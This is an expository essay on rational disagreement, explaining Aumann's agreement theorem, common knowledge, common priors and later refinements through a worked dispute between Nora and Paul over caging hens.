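# Can honest truth-seekers go on disagreeing, and which premises must they share to agree?

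## What counts as an honest and lasting disagreement

Philosophers, economists and probability theorists all study disagreement between people who are sincere and well informed. Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic who wrote before 235 AD, argued that people who disagree face equally strong reasons on each side, and so cannot judge their own perspective to be the better one. The modern debate dates from 1976, when Robert Aumann proved that two people cannot disagree if they would believe the same things given the same information and are fully aware of each other's opinions. In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), Cowen and Hanson contrast this result with ordinary life, where virtually any two intelligent people can quickly find a topic to disagree about, and often move further apart the longer they talk. Either people are less rational than they should be, or the theorem assumes more than rationality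 requires. To find out which, we need to know what kind of disagreement is in question.

Nora supports a proposal to ban cages for egg-laying hens, and Paul opposes it. Both have read a good deal about poultry farming and say what they really think, and neither is arguing just to win. Their disagreement could still have quite different causes.

Nora says that cages are cruel and Paul says that they are not, but they may mean different things by "cruel". If Nora calls a practice cruel whenever it causes avoidable suffering, while Paul keeps the word for people who want animals to suffer, they could agree on everything that happens in the shed and still disagree about whether to call it cruel. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, counts a dispute as verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression and the rest of the dispute arises wholly from that. William James gives a well-known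 example. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and onlookers argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the animal, but not if it means passing in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Once the onlookers agree on a meaning, they have nothing left to argue about. Such disputes can still matter, because a law or a contract may depend on what the word means. Chalmers mentions "marriage", "murder" and "torture" as words of this kind. If a statute already forbids cruelty to animals, the meaning of "cruel" could decide whether the cages stay.

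Nora and Paul may also disagree because they have different information. Nora has seen inspection reports on caged flocks, while Paul has talked to vets who treat the injuries hens get in barns. Or one of them may have made a mistake. Paul notices that twice as many hens died in barns this year as last, but overlooks that the barns held three times as many hens. Feldman and Warfield (2010), in *Disagreement*, set cases like this aside as simple performance errors, since nobody has much reason to defer to a colleague who was distracted or blundered. Nora and Paul could, at least in principle, end both kinds of disagreement by sharing what they know and checking the arithmetic.

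Even after Nora and Paul have done all that, they may start from different estimates of how likely it is that hens do better in barns, and nothing either of them knows may explain the difference. They may also have different moral premises, meaning basic claims about value or duty that a person does not derive from other claims. Nora thinks that hens have moral status, meaning that their suffering counts morally for its own sake, and Paul thinks that they have none. Or their interests may conflict. If Paul owns an egg farm, he could accept all of Nora's claims, including the moral ones, and still vote against the ban because it would ruin him. He and Nora would then be in conflict without disagreeing about whether the ban is right, and compensation might do more than argument to resolve it. Real disputes usually involve several of these differences at once, and the people in them often cannot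 tell which one divides them.

### Honesty, competence and impartiality

An honest truth-seeker says what she believes and tries to believe what is true. This definition follows Cowen and Hanson, who observe that both sides in a typical disagreement think they meet it. Williams (2002), in *Truth and Truthfulness*, calls the first half Sincerity, meaning that what you say reveals what you believe, and the second Accuracy, meaning that "you do the best you can to acquire true beliefs".

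Whether both halves belong to honesty is debatable. The philosopher Christian Miller, in the Miller's Book Review interview *Can We Be Honest?*, holds that honesty depends on the truth as a person sees it. Someone who said four thousand years ago that the Earth was flat was honest but mistaken, and how well people form their beliefs is a separate matter. In *Honest Behavior*, Cooper, Cohen and colleagues (2023) take the opposite view, arguing that a fully honest person seeks the truth, speaks it, and also fosters an understanding of it in others. By that standard, a chief executive who reports true earnings so cheerfully that shareholders misjudge the firm's health has not been honest. They reviewed 169 empirical articles on honesty and found that two-thirds looked at accurate versus false reporting, while only a handful looked at how people search for, evaluate or take in information.

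How we use the word "honesty" matters little for the question of agreement, but both of Williams's virtues, sincerity and accuracy, have to be present. Nora can learn about hens from Paul's opinion only if he reports it sincerely and made some effort to get it right. If he sincerely reports a careless opinion, she learns mostly about Paul.

Cooper and colleagues also count a person who means to inform others but keeps failing as less honest than one who succeeds. That seems to mix honesty with competence, and it is clearer to treat them separately. Competence is the ability to get from the available evidence to the right answer. People can be honest without being competent, and they can be both and still be wrong. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of Williams's *Truth and Truthfulness* gives the example of a member of a primitive society who shouts that a bear is coming when it is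 an enemy in a bear suit. The warning is sincere and as careful as circumstances allow, but it is false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two siblings are equally honest and equally good at remembering childhood events, but one remembers the family piano in the living room and the other remembers it in the den. At least one of them is mistaken, though neither has been dishonest or stupid.

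An impartial person does not let what she wants to be true distort how she interprets the evidence. According to *A Bayesian Solution to Hallsson's Puzzle*, research on political belief finds that intelligence and familiarity with the evidence are associated with motivated cognition, the habit of interpreting evidence selectively to justify a conclusion one already wants. So if Paul owns the egg farm, Nora has some reason to discount his opinion about the health of hens, even though he knows more about hens than she does and is not lying. He may still be an honest truth-seeker, since people can try to believe what is true and fail to notice their own bias, but he would no longer be one if he noticed his bias and did nothing about it.

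### Credence, prior and posterior

Theorists give beliefs degrees so that they can ask exactly how far Nora or Paul should shift on learning something new. A person's credence in a claim is how probable she takes it to be, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Her prior is her credence before she takes a given piece of evidence into account, and her posterior is her credence afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the prior to the posterior.

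Suppose the claim is that hens become healthier when farmers move them from cages to barns, and the evidence is a trial in which the flocks that moved became healthier. Nora and Paul agree that such a trial has a 0.8 chance of showing an improvement if the claim is true, and a 0.2 chance of showing one through luck or poor measurement if it is false.

Paul's prior is 0.2. Picture a hundred situations that look to him exactly like this one. In 20 of them the claim is true, and 16 of those 20 trials show an improvement. In the other 80 the claim is false, and 16 of those trials show an improvement too. An improvement therefore turns up in 32 situations, and the claim is true in half of them, so Paul's posterior is 0.5. With H for the claim and E for the evidence, the rule is:

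P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

For Paul that comes to 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.16) = 0.5. Nora begins at 0.6, so hers comes to 0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.08), or about 0.86. Both have calculated correctly and moved towards the claim, but they still disagree. An improvement is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the trial multiplies each person's odds by four. Paul's odds go from 1:4 to 1:1, and Nora's go from 3:2 to 6:1. Her odds are six times his both before and after the trial.

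Nora's prior of 0.6 may itself be a posterior, based on earlier evidence that Paul has not seen. If so, the gap between their priors comes from a difference in information, and sharing their evidence would close it. The common prior assumption is that every such gap arises this way, so two people with the same information would have the same credences. Bayes' rule does not imply this assumption, because it determines how a person updates her prior but puts few limits on which prior she starts with. Cowen and Hanson report views ranging from the claim that rational priors must be the same for everyone to the claim that any prior is rational.

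### Common knowledge

Aumann's theorem requires that the parties' opinions be common knowledge, which is an unusually strong form of knowing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) introduces the idea with a class whose instructor is going to be late. Each student has learned this privately and may think she is the only one who knows. Then one student says openly that the instructor told him about the delay. The fact is now common knowledge, because everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

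The endless series changes what people can work out, as a puzzle about a barbecue in the same entry shows. In its two-person form, both diners have sauce on their faces, and neither can see their own. The cook announces that at least one of them has sauce on their face, and says he will keep ringing a bell until anyone who is messy has wiped it off. Each diner already knew that at least one face was messy, from looking across the table. At the first ring nobody moves. Each diner then reasons, "If my face were clean, the other diner would have seen no sauce, realised that the messy face was theirs, and wiped it. They did not, so there must be sauce on mine." Both wipe their faces at the second ring.

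Before the announcement, each diner knew that someone was messy but could not be sure that the other knew it, so neither would have learned anything from the other sitting still. Nora and Paul are in a similar position if each has read the other's article about hens but doesn't know whether the other has read theirs. Nora can't conclude much from Paul keeping his opinion, because he may never have come across hers. Once their opinions are common knowledge, each can draw conclusions from the fact that the other hasn't changed their mind.

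### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

Nora and Paul can be right or wrong about whether hens are healthier in barns. The American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson (1908–1979) thought that moral disputes also involve disagreement in attitude. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, he held that people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot all be true, and in attitude when they favour or oppose things in ways that cannot all be satisfied. In both cases, at least one of them must also have a motive to challenge or alter the other's view. A dispute about what people's attitudes are, such as whether most voters want the ban, is still a disagreement in belief.

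Stevenson's own example is a union and a company arguing over wages. They disagree in attitude because the union favors higher pay and the company opposes it. They probably also disagree in belief, about how much the cost of living has risen or how large a raise the company could afford while still making a profit. Stevenson held that the attitudes make the dispute an ethical one. The ethical issue would remain open if both sides agreed on every fact they had considered but still had different aims, and it would end once their attitudes agreed, even if some facts were still unsettled. Attitudes also determine which facts are relevant, according to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 10 Summary* of his essay on ethical disagreement. For example, a trial of hens' health matters little to a person who gives hens no moral status. Stevenson concluded that some ethical disputes may have no rational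 resolution, and Yale refused him tenure, apparently for that reason.

One can use the distinction without accepting Stevenson's theory that moral judgments consist at least partly of attitudes. Many philosophers think moral judgments are beliefs, true or false like any others. If they are right, the dispute over whether hens have moral status is itself a disagreement in belief. This affects how far Aumann's argument extends, because the argument covers disputes in which people agree on what the answer would be in each imaginable world and disagree only about which of those worlds is the real one. Cowen and Hanson say that it can apply even to morality, when people believe that moral questions have objectively correct answers. On Stevenson's view, Nora and Paul could agree completely about which world they live in and still disagree about the ban. The term "moral premise" does not assume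 either account.

A mere difference of taste falls short of both kinds of disagreement. In another of Stevenson's examples, two people want to dine together, but one would like a restaurant with music and the other a quiet one. They disagree because they need a single plan. If each had meant to eat alone, their tastes would only have differed, and neither would have had a reason to change the other's mind. People still argue about taste, though. Andy Egan, in a chapter that Feldman and Warfield introduce, suggests that such arguments are about which properties each person attributes to himself or herself, and that this explains why they so often seem defective. Nora and Paul are like the two people who want to dine together, because one law will cover every farm. Paul also thinks that Nora is wrong, not just that her concern for hens is a taste he doesn't share.

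People can also be in a state of disagreement without arguing, as when two strangers who have never heard of each other hold opposite opinions. Here, a disagreement counts as lasting if the parties still differ after they have agreed on what their words mean, told each other what they know, checked their reasoning and made their opinions common knowledge. People converge when they come to hold the same view through evidence and argument. Paul and Nora have not converged if he gives in because he is tired or because his neighbours have stopped speaking to him.

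Two questions arise about people like Nora and Paul. Can they go on disagreeing even if neither has reasoned badly or ignored something they should have considered? And which priors or moral premises must they share from the start for debate to end in agreement?

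## Why people with the same prior cannot knowingly disagree

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved his theorem in four pages and said it was "mathematically trivial" once one had the right framework. But Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, recall that when they came across the paper in 1977, neither they nor their adviser, the economist Kenneth Arrow, could believe the theorem or work it out.

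### The theorem and its proof

The framework starts with a list of states of the world, kept finite here to simplify the mathematics. Each state is a full description of everything relevant, and exactly one is true. A person's information divides the list into cells that do not overlap, and this division is her partition. She learns which cell contains the true state but cannot tell the states within that cell apart. The common prior gives every state a probability above zero. Her posterior for a claim is the share of her cell's probability that belongs to states in which the claim is true.

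To find out what is common knowledge, we start with the true state and list every state that Nora cannot rule out. For each of those, we add the states that Paul could not rule out if it were the true one. We then add the states that Nora could not rule out if any of these were the true one, and continue alternating until there are no new states to add. The resulting set is the public event. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state of the public event, because Nora knows it if it holds throughout her cell, knows that Paul knows it if it holds throughout every cell of his that overlaps hers, and so on. The public event can be divided into whole cells of Nora's, and also into whole cells of Paul's.

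Aumann's theorem is that two people with the same prior must have equal posteriors for a claim if those posteriors are common knowledge. Let A be the claim and E the public event, and suppose it is common knowledge that Nora's posterior for A is q and Paul's is r.

1. Nora's posterior is q in every state of E, so A has a share q of the probability of each of her cells in E.
2. Her cells make up the whole of E. Adding them together, A has a share q of E, so P(A and E) = q × P(E).
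3. Paul's cells also make up the whole of E, and his posterior is r in each of them, so P(A and E) = r × P(E).
4. Both equations use the same prior, so q = r.

Similarly, if 40 per cent of the pupils in every class at a school are girls, then 40 per cent of the school's pupils are girls. If the same pupils all take buses home, and every bus has the same percentage of girls, that percentage must also be 40. The argument fails if two people count the pupils differently, which corresponds to having different priors.

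Nora and Paul do not have to show each other their evidence. In Aumann's example, two people have a coin of unknown bias and begin by thinking every bias equally likely. Each tosses the coin once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. Their credences that the next toss will be heads are then 2/3 and 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Working this out is harder if each has made several tosses and neither knows how many the other made. A credence of 2/3 could then come from a single head or from three heads in four tosses, and each person may be inclined to give more weight to their own tosses. They may still differ after one revision, but the theorem implies that they will keep revising until their credences are equal.

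### Nine farms

An inspector has picked one of nine farms by lot, so states 1 to 9 are equally likely. Farms 3 and 4 have sick flocks, and the claim is that the state is 3 or 4. Nora finds out which road the farm is on, and Paul finds out which company supplies its feed. They have the same map, which shows that the roads divide the farms into {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}, and the feed companies divide them into {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9}. The inspector has picked farm 1.

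Nora knows that it is farm 1, 2 or 3, so her credence in the claim is 1/3. Paul knows that it is one of the first four, so his is 1/2. Nora knows that Paul's credence is 1/2 because all three farms on her road buy from the same company. Paul knows that hers is 1/3 because she would have that credence on either of the roads he thinks possible. But he cannot rule out farm 4, and if it were farm 4, Nora would not know whether his credence was 1/2 or 0. Their credences are therefore not common knowledge, and the theorem does not yet apply. Aumann uses a similar case with four states to show that merely knowing each other's posteriors is not enough.

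Nora and Paul now announce their credences, both speaking at the same moment in each round.

| Round | Nora | Paul | What a listener with the map can rule out | Farms left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 7, 8 and 9 from Nora's figure; 5 to 9 from Paul's | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 4, from Nora's figure | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | nothing more | 1, 2, 3 |

In the first round neither hears an unexpected figure, but it is now common knowledge that the farm is one of the first four. If it had been farm 4, Nora would have known from her road that it was 4, 5 or 6, and she would have inferred from Paul's 1/2 that it was 4. She would then have announced 1 in the second round. Instead, she repeats 1/3 and Paul repeats 1/2. Paul can now rule out farm 4, though someone without the map would think the two were just being stubborn. He learns from Nora's unchanged figure just as each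 diner at the barbecue learned something from the other sitting still.

### How long agreement takes

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that exchanges like this always end in agreement if the number of states is finite. As long as someone is still learning from the announcements, the list of publicly possible states keeps getting shorter, which cannot go on forever. Once nobody learns anything more, the two credences are common knowledge, and so they are equal. However, for any number of rounds, there is a case in which two people keep repeating their different credences for that many rounds and then suddenly agree.

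In their 2023 paper they went further and showed that almost any finite series of opinions could be the beginning of a rational conversation between people with a common prior. The only exception is a series in which someone declares a credence of 0 or 1 and the other does not immediately agree. In one of their examples, two people take turns stating their credences, and each says 1/4 twice and then 3/4. So nobody can tell from the record of an unfinished argument that the speakers are irrational or that their priors differ. Much of the apparent evidence against the theorem is therefore consistent with it, but the theorem also predicts very little unless someone can say how long the conversation should last.

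In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Aaronson proved that approximate agreement need not take long, though he had begun with the conjecture that honest people disagree because agreeing would take too long. Suppose two people take turns stating their credences, and want the chance that they are still more than ε apart to be at most δ. They need at most 1/(δε²) messages, however much each of them knows. That is 64 messages for a three-in-four chance of being within 1/4 of each other, and 1,000 for a nine-in-ten chance of being within 1/10.

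To prove this, Aaronson squares a person's credence in each state and averages the squares over all the states, weighted by the prior. This average tends to rise as people learn more, because informed credences lie nearer to 0 or 1. As long as the two people's credences differ by more than ε with probability greater than δ, each message leaves the listener with an average more than δε² higher than the speaker's. Since the average cannot exceed 1, this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times. Each person can even just say "high", "medium" or "low", compared with what an onlooker who had heard only the conversation would think. The proof then gives a bound of the same form, but about 3,000 times larger.

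The chance of agreement is calculated from the shared prior, so Nora and Paul would both expect to agree, but they could take much longer if the truth is something they both thought extremely unlikely. Each of them also has to work out a new credence after every message. Aaronson gives a method for people with limited computing power, but the time it takes grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is already about 260,000 when ε and δ are both 1/4. He admits that the method is not practical, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) still lists efficient computation among the open questions. Aaronson's conclusion that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement is convincing for the amount of communication required, but less so for the amount of computation.

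Nora and Paul could also agree without having made good use of what they know. Lehrer and Samet (2011), in *Agreeing to agree*, describe two firms, each either making a profit or losing money, whose owners know only their own firm's results. Suppose the four combinations are equally likely and the claim is that both firms are in the same position. Each owner has a credence of 1/2 in the claim, whatever their own firm's results are. Their agreement is common knowledge, and they would learn nothing by exchanging credences, though they could find out whether the claim is true by sharing their results. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) mentions later work on when the agreed credence matches the one people would reach by sharing all their information. In general it need not, so truth-seekers have reason to exchange evidence as well as conclusions.

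### Predicting what the other will think

Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, proved a result that applies during a conversation, not only at its end. If Nora and Paul have a common prior, Nora can never truthfully tell Paul in which direction his later opinion will differ from her present one, even if either of them receives new private information in the meantime.

Before anyone speaks in the farm example, Nora can privately predict that Paul's credence is 1/6 higher than hers. But announcing this would make it false. If the farm had been on the second road, she would have expected his credence to average 1/6, below her own 1/3. On the third road, both credences would have been 0. So if she says "yours is higher than mine", Paul can tell that the farm is on the first road, and his credence falls to 1/3. Averaged over the nine farms, the gaps she would expect are zero. Hanson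 shows that these gaps always average to zero over the public event, so if everyone knows that the expected gap is never negative, it must be zero everywhere.

Aaronson gives an example that shows how far this is from ordinary conversation. Bob thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050. Alice hears this and says 90 per cent. If they have a common prior, she should expect him to move to 90 on average, perhaps to 85 or 95 depending on what else he knows. Her estimate already takes his 5 per cent into account, and she has no reason to expect the rest of his knowledge to push the estimate up rather than down. Many people in her place would expect Bob to go up only to 10 or 15 per cent, out of politeness.

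Nora, by contrast, can usually tell before she speaks that Paul will still be less worried about hens than she is, and Paul can tell too. This is harder to explain away than a long argument, because it conflicts with Hanson's result even if they never finish the conversation. At least one of the result's assumptions must be false of them.

The same reasoning applies to bets. Suppose Nora will pay Paul £3 if the inspector picked a farm with a sick flock, and Paul will pay her £2 if not. With her credence at 1/3 and his at 1/2, both expect to gain. But Lehrer and Samet explain that agreeing to a bet reveals information. Paul's first yes shows that the farm is one of the first four. Nora would then refuse if it were farm 4, so when she says yes again, Paul can rule out farm 4. His credence falls to 1/3, he now expects to lose, and he withdraws. Someone who is eager to bet against you probably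 knows something, and if you share a prior, that is a reason to reconsider the bet before accepting it.

### When common knowledge is only approximate

People rarely have common knowledge in the strict sense. If Nora emails Paul her credence, the email may not arrive, and even if it does, she cannot be certain that it did. The theorem would be of little use if such a small doubt allowed people to disagree by any amount.

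Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in 1989 that a version of Aumann's agreement theorem holds under common p-belief, a weaker condition than common knowledge. Two people have common p-belief in a fact if an event has occurred that, whenever it occurs, leads each of them to give probability at least p to both the event and the fact. An announcement in a slightly noisy room is an example of such an event. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) states the result in Zvika Neeman's later form. If people with a common prior have common p-belief in their posteriors, those posteriors differ by at most 1 − p. They are within 0.05 of each other when p is 0.95, and equal when p is 1, as in Aumann's theorem. The paper also proves versions for some measures of belief other than ordinary probability, provided that degrees of belief can be added together and meet a few further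 conditions.

The two people must be nearly certain; knowing a good deal about what the other person knows is not enough. In the farm example, each person knew the other's credence exactly before the first round, yet their credences were still 1/6 apart.

Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, use two numbers to measure how far a fact is from being common knowledge. Both numbers relate to an event that the two people can nearly always recognise when it happens. δ limits how far each person's information falls short of identifying that event exactly, and ε limits how much of the event's probability lies where the fact is false. If the fact is that the two posteriors have certain values, those values differ by at most (2δ + ε)/(1 + δ), provided 3δ + 2ε is at most 1. With both numbers at 0.01, the gap is at most about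 0.03. Unlike the earlier bounds, this one also covers quantities that vary continuously.

People usually know each other's opinions only roughly. Even then, if it is common knowledge that Nora's credence lies in one range and Paul's in another, the two ranges must overlap. For example, it cannot be common knowledge that hers is between 0.6 and 0.8 and his is between 0.1 and 0.3. Small imperfections in what people know about each other therefore allow only small disagreements.

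### Sharing a prior without knowing it

In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman objects that the usual statement of the theorem leaves out some of what the proof needs. Two people must have the same prior and also have common knowledge of which prior it is.

In his first example there are six states, and the claim is that the true state is even-numbered. A woman called Evens learns whether the state is in {1,2}, {3,4} or {5,6}. Her prior always makes all six states equally likely, so her posterior for the claim is 1/2 whatever she learns. A man called Odds learns whether the state is in {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}. In states 1 to 3 he has the same prior as Evens, and his posterior is 1/3. In states 4 to 6 he has a different prior, which gives 4/9 to state 5 and 1/9 to each of the others, and his posterior is again 1/3. Both posteriors are common knowledge because they are the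 same in every state. If the true state is 1, Evens and Odds have the same prior and have both updated correctly, but they still disagree. Odds knows that they share a prior, but he doesn't know that Evens knows it. He can't rule out state 3, and in state 3 she couldn't rule out state 4, where their priors differ.

Even if rational people with a common prior always had common knowledge that they share one, they could still disagree. Lederman constructs a second case in which people have this knowledge but lack common knowledge of which prior they share, and their posteriors are 2/3 and 1/2. A stronger objection is that if there is a single rational prior, people can find out what it is by pure thought, so ideally rational people would all know it. Lederman answers that the right prior might depend on facts about physics that nobody can discover by thought alone. He adds that even if pure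 thought could identify the prior, a rational person may be unsure of things that pure thought could settle. For example, one can reasonably be uncertain about Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

Lederman's cases already include each person's prior in the description of the state, as Aumann does with their partitions, so including it does not help. More conversation does help, at least for Evens and Odds. Suppose Evens asks Odds for his credence that the state is 5. He says 0 in states 1 to 3 and 2/3 in states 4 to 6, so from his answer both know which prior he has. The theorem then applies to the three remaining states. If the true state is 1, Evens repeats her credence of 1/2, Odds rules out state 3, and he changes his credence to 1/2. Their disagreement lasted only because they had talked about a single claim. But this remedy requires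 people to report their priors, and Lederman points out that they may not know them. If your prior depends on what you would believe with less information, you could easily be wrong about it.

Two of his other cases are closer to everyday disagreements. In one, Arnheim and Diotima have common knowledge of their prior, under which six states are equally likely, and they consider the claim that the state is 1 or 6. Arnheim can tell only whether the state is in {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}, so his posterior is always 1/3. Diotima can tell only whether it is in {1,2} or {3,4,5,6}. In states 1 and 2 she correctly arrives at 1/2, and in the other four she would arrive at 1/2 by mistake. If the state is 1, both have reasoned perfectly, but Arnheim cannot rule out state 3, in which Diotima would have made a mistake. They can therefore disagree even though both posteriors are common knowledge. Aumann himself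 noticed a related possibility, that people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of bias.

In the last case, perception is blurred. An eight-sided die decides which of several rectangles Clarisse sees from a distance, and she cannot tell apart sizes that differ by less than 0.6 centimetres. Middling rectangles resemble more of the others than extreme ones do, so the outcomes she cannot rule out form overlapping groups instead of separate cells. Lederman chooses the sizes so that, whichever rectangle she sees, half of the outcomes she cannot rule out are extreme, so her credence that the rectangle is extreme is always 1/2. Walter sees nothing, and five of the eight outcomes are extreme, so his credence is 5/8. Both credences are common knowledge, but the second step of the proof fails because adding up Clarisse's groups counts the middling rectangles too often.

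These cases fall outside Aumann's mathematical model, so they do not refute his theorem, but they show that two people who disagree openly may still have the same prior.

### Imprecise public information

People with the same prior may also end up with different credences after hearing the same news. To use Bayes' rule, Nora must know how probable a report would be if the claim were true and how probable if it were false. Often she does not, because she does not know how the source arrived at the report. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2026) studies people who trust such a report and change their credences as little as they can to fit it. There are many ways to measure the size of a change. Many of them give the same credences as Bayes' rule when the news is simply that some event has happened, but they can give different credences from one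 another when the news is vaguer.

Suppose Nora and Paul both give a probability of 1/3 to each of three outcomes of a treatment for sick hens: no recovery, partial recovery and full recovery. A laboratory then reports that full recovery is at least twice as likely as partial recovery. Paul minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, from his old credences to his new ones. He ends with about 0.35 for no recovery, 0.22 for partial and 0.44 for full. Nora uses the same measure with the old and new credences swapped. She keeps no recovery at 1/3 and gives 2/9 to partial and 4/9 to full. Their new credences differ only slightly, but they differ even though Nora and Paul had the same prior, heard the same report and applied their rules correctly.

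Dominiak and colleagues also show that all of these measures give the same answer if the report only puts the probability of an event between two limits, such as a chance of rain between 60 and 70 per cent. They also show that if people know how the source produces its reports, they can treat a report as ordinary evidence and reach the usual Bayesian posterior. A defender of the theorem can therefore say that Nora and Paul never had a common prior in the full sense, because such a prior would also cover how likely the laboratory was to issue each possible report. Aaronson similarly says that a common prior would include common probabilities for every way of reading an ambiguous sentence and every way of weighing evidence.

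That defence works, but it makes the assumption much more demanding. Dominiak and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect anyone to have definite credences about everything an opaque source might report, and they show that almost any change of mind would count as Bayesian if people could choose those credences freely. Nora and Paul could agree on every question about hens before the report arrives and still lack the common prior that the theorem requires, because they have not settled on credences about what the laboratory might report.

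## Whether you may favour your own judgment over an equal's

Aumann's theorem does not cover people whose priors differ. Nora began with a credence of 0.6 that barns are healthier for hens, and Paul began with 0.2. If that difference isn't based on evidence, they can tell each other everything they know and still disagree. Whether they can reasonably disagree depends on whether reasonable people can have different priors. It also depends on how much weight Nora should give Paul's opinion if she thinks he is as good a judge as she is.

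### For and against a common prior

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Robert Aumann held that rational people with the same information would always have the same credences. Cowen and Hanson give the usual argument, that beliefs should differ only where information differs. Suppose two jurors hear the same testimony, and one is surer of the defendant's guilt because she is gloomier. Her gloom has nothing to do with the crime, so it is hard to see why it should affect the verdict.

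Another argument concerns bets. Suppose a ticket pays £10 if barns are healthier. Nora will pay up to £6 for it, and Paul will sell it for anything over £2. A dealer who buys from Paul and sells to Nora can make nearly £4 whatever the truth about barns, and Nora and Paul together lose that amount. The dealer could not do this if their credences were equal. But they are certain to lose only as a pair, since each made a bet that might have paid off. The argument therefore matters only to people with a reason to protect their joint finances.

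Cowen and Hanson also ask why we expect a person to keep the same prior throughout her life, changing her credences only as she learns or forgets things. If the reason is that each past self caused the next, it applies to parents and children too. Since all humans have common ancestors, all humans should then have the same prior. Most people don't accept that conclusion, so they need another reason to demand more consistency between Nora at twenty and Nora at forty than between Nora and Paul.

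Critics doubt that the assumption makes sense. A prior is supposed to be what someone would believe before receiving any information, but Nora never went through such a stage. Gul (1998) rejected Aumann's case in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*. Bonanno and Nehring (1996) report in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* that Gul and others question what a common prior could mean where no earlier stage existed. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why economists let people differ in their tastes but not in their probabilities. Leonard Savage's standard theory of choice derives both separately for each person.

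The comparison with tastes has some force, because we can't tell from choices alone whether a belief or a taste explains them. If Paul refuses to build a barn, he may think that hens would not benefit, or he may not care much whether they do. Hanson replies, in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, that calling an event unlikely means something different from calling it unimportant. Paul can be wrong about whether hens would benefit in a way that he can't be wrong about liking music with his dinner.

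Treating priors as beyond criticism also means accepting almost every belief as rational, because evidence rarely settles a question with certainty. Paul could start out certain that every trial favouring barns is a forgery, and then no such trial would change his mind. The mathematician Ziv Hellman reports a related worry among economists, that models without common priors can generate virtually any outcome, though *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes this. Anyone who thinks some beliefs are irrational has to rule out some priors, but it does not follow that they must rule out all but one.

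The agreement theorem needs less than a common prior. In *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, Yang and Brandenburger (2026) replace the common prior with local consistency, under which two people with the same information have the same probabilities. Each person has a list of things she might learn and the credences she would have after learning each. The two people's credences need to match only for the smallest event that contains the truth and is on both lists. Each person must also be certain of her own credences, and anything she is certain of must count as part of her information. The two people's credences are then equal if they are common certainty, meaning that both people are certain of them, certain that the other is certain, and so on.

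Suppose a flock is ill, and the cause is a virus, a parasite, damp or bad feed. Before any tests, Nora is certain that it is the virus or the parasite, and Paul is certain that it is damp or feed. Although their starting opinions are completely opposed, both would give the virus a credence of 1/2 if they learned that the cause was the virus or the parasite, so they would agree if a test showed this.

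People can also start with the same prior and end up disagreeing. Suppose Nora and Paul are both certain at first that the cause is bad feed. Nora then learns that it is the parasite or damp, and becomes certain that it is the parasite. Paul learns only that it is not the feed, and becomes certain that it is damp. Their shared prior did not determine what they should believe if the feed turned out to be fine. Aumann avoided such cases by assuming that the prior gives a probability above zero to anything the two people could learn between them. In Yang and Brandenburger's version, once each person's certainties count as information, the disagreement violates local consistency, because Nora and Paul would respond differently to learning that the cause was the parasite or damp.

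Local consistency is easier to accept than a common prior because it doesn't require anyone to imagine knowing nothing. But someone who thinks probabilities are as personal as tastes will reject both.

### Are typical disagreements dishonest?

Cowen and Hanson ask whether people live up to the standards they apply to others, without trying to settle which priors are rational. They call a disagreement dishonest if it exists mainly because the parties fail to meet those standards.

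1. Honest truth-seekers with a common prior do not knowingly disagree.
2. People knowingly disagree all the time, and differences in their priors are the best explanation.
3. Most of these differences come from self-favouring priors, which tell each person, before any evidence, that she reasons better than others.
4. People condemn self-favouring beliefs when they see them in others.
5. So people in a typical disagreement are breaking a standard that they themselves uphold.

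The claim about people with a common prior holds up fairly well. Lederman's cases are exceptions, but at least some of them disappear if people talk for longer. Cowen and Hanson add that people need not be fully rational. A sensible chief executive can issue sound statements for a company full of irrational employees by correcting for their biases, and a person with a "rational core" could correct for her own impulses in the same way.

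To explain why people disagree anyway, Cowen and Hanson first consider whether they are lying or have never heard of the theory. But most people feel that they believe what they say, and people who have studied the theory still disagree, even with each other. Hanson has also proved that limited computing power alone can't explain disagreement between people who try to get as close as they can to the Bayesian answer and make a few simple calculations. If they knowingly disagree about a fact, they would also knowingly disagree about something to which private information is irrelevant. His proof doesn't cover people who never attempt the calculations, which probably includes most of us in most arguments.

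The evidence for self-favouring priors includes a survey in which 94 per cent of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists surveyed expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. Cowen and Hanson argue that nobody could inherit a separate opinion on every topic, because there are more topics than human DNA has room to encode. A single inherited belief that one reasons better than others would be enough to cause disagreement, because people form different first impressions of a subject by chance and then trust their own more than other people's.

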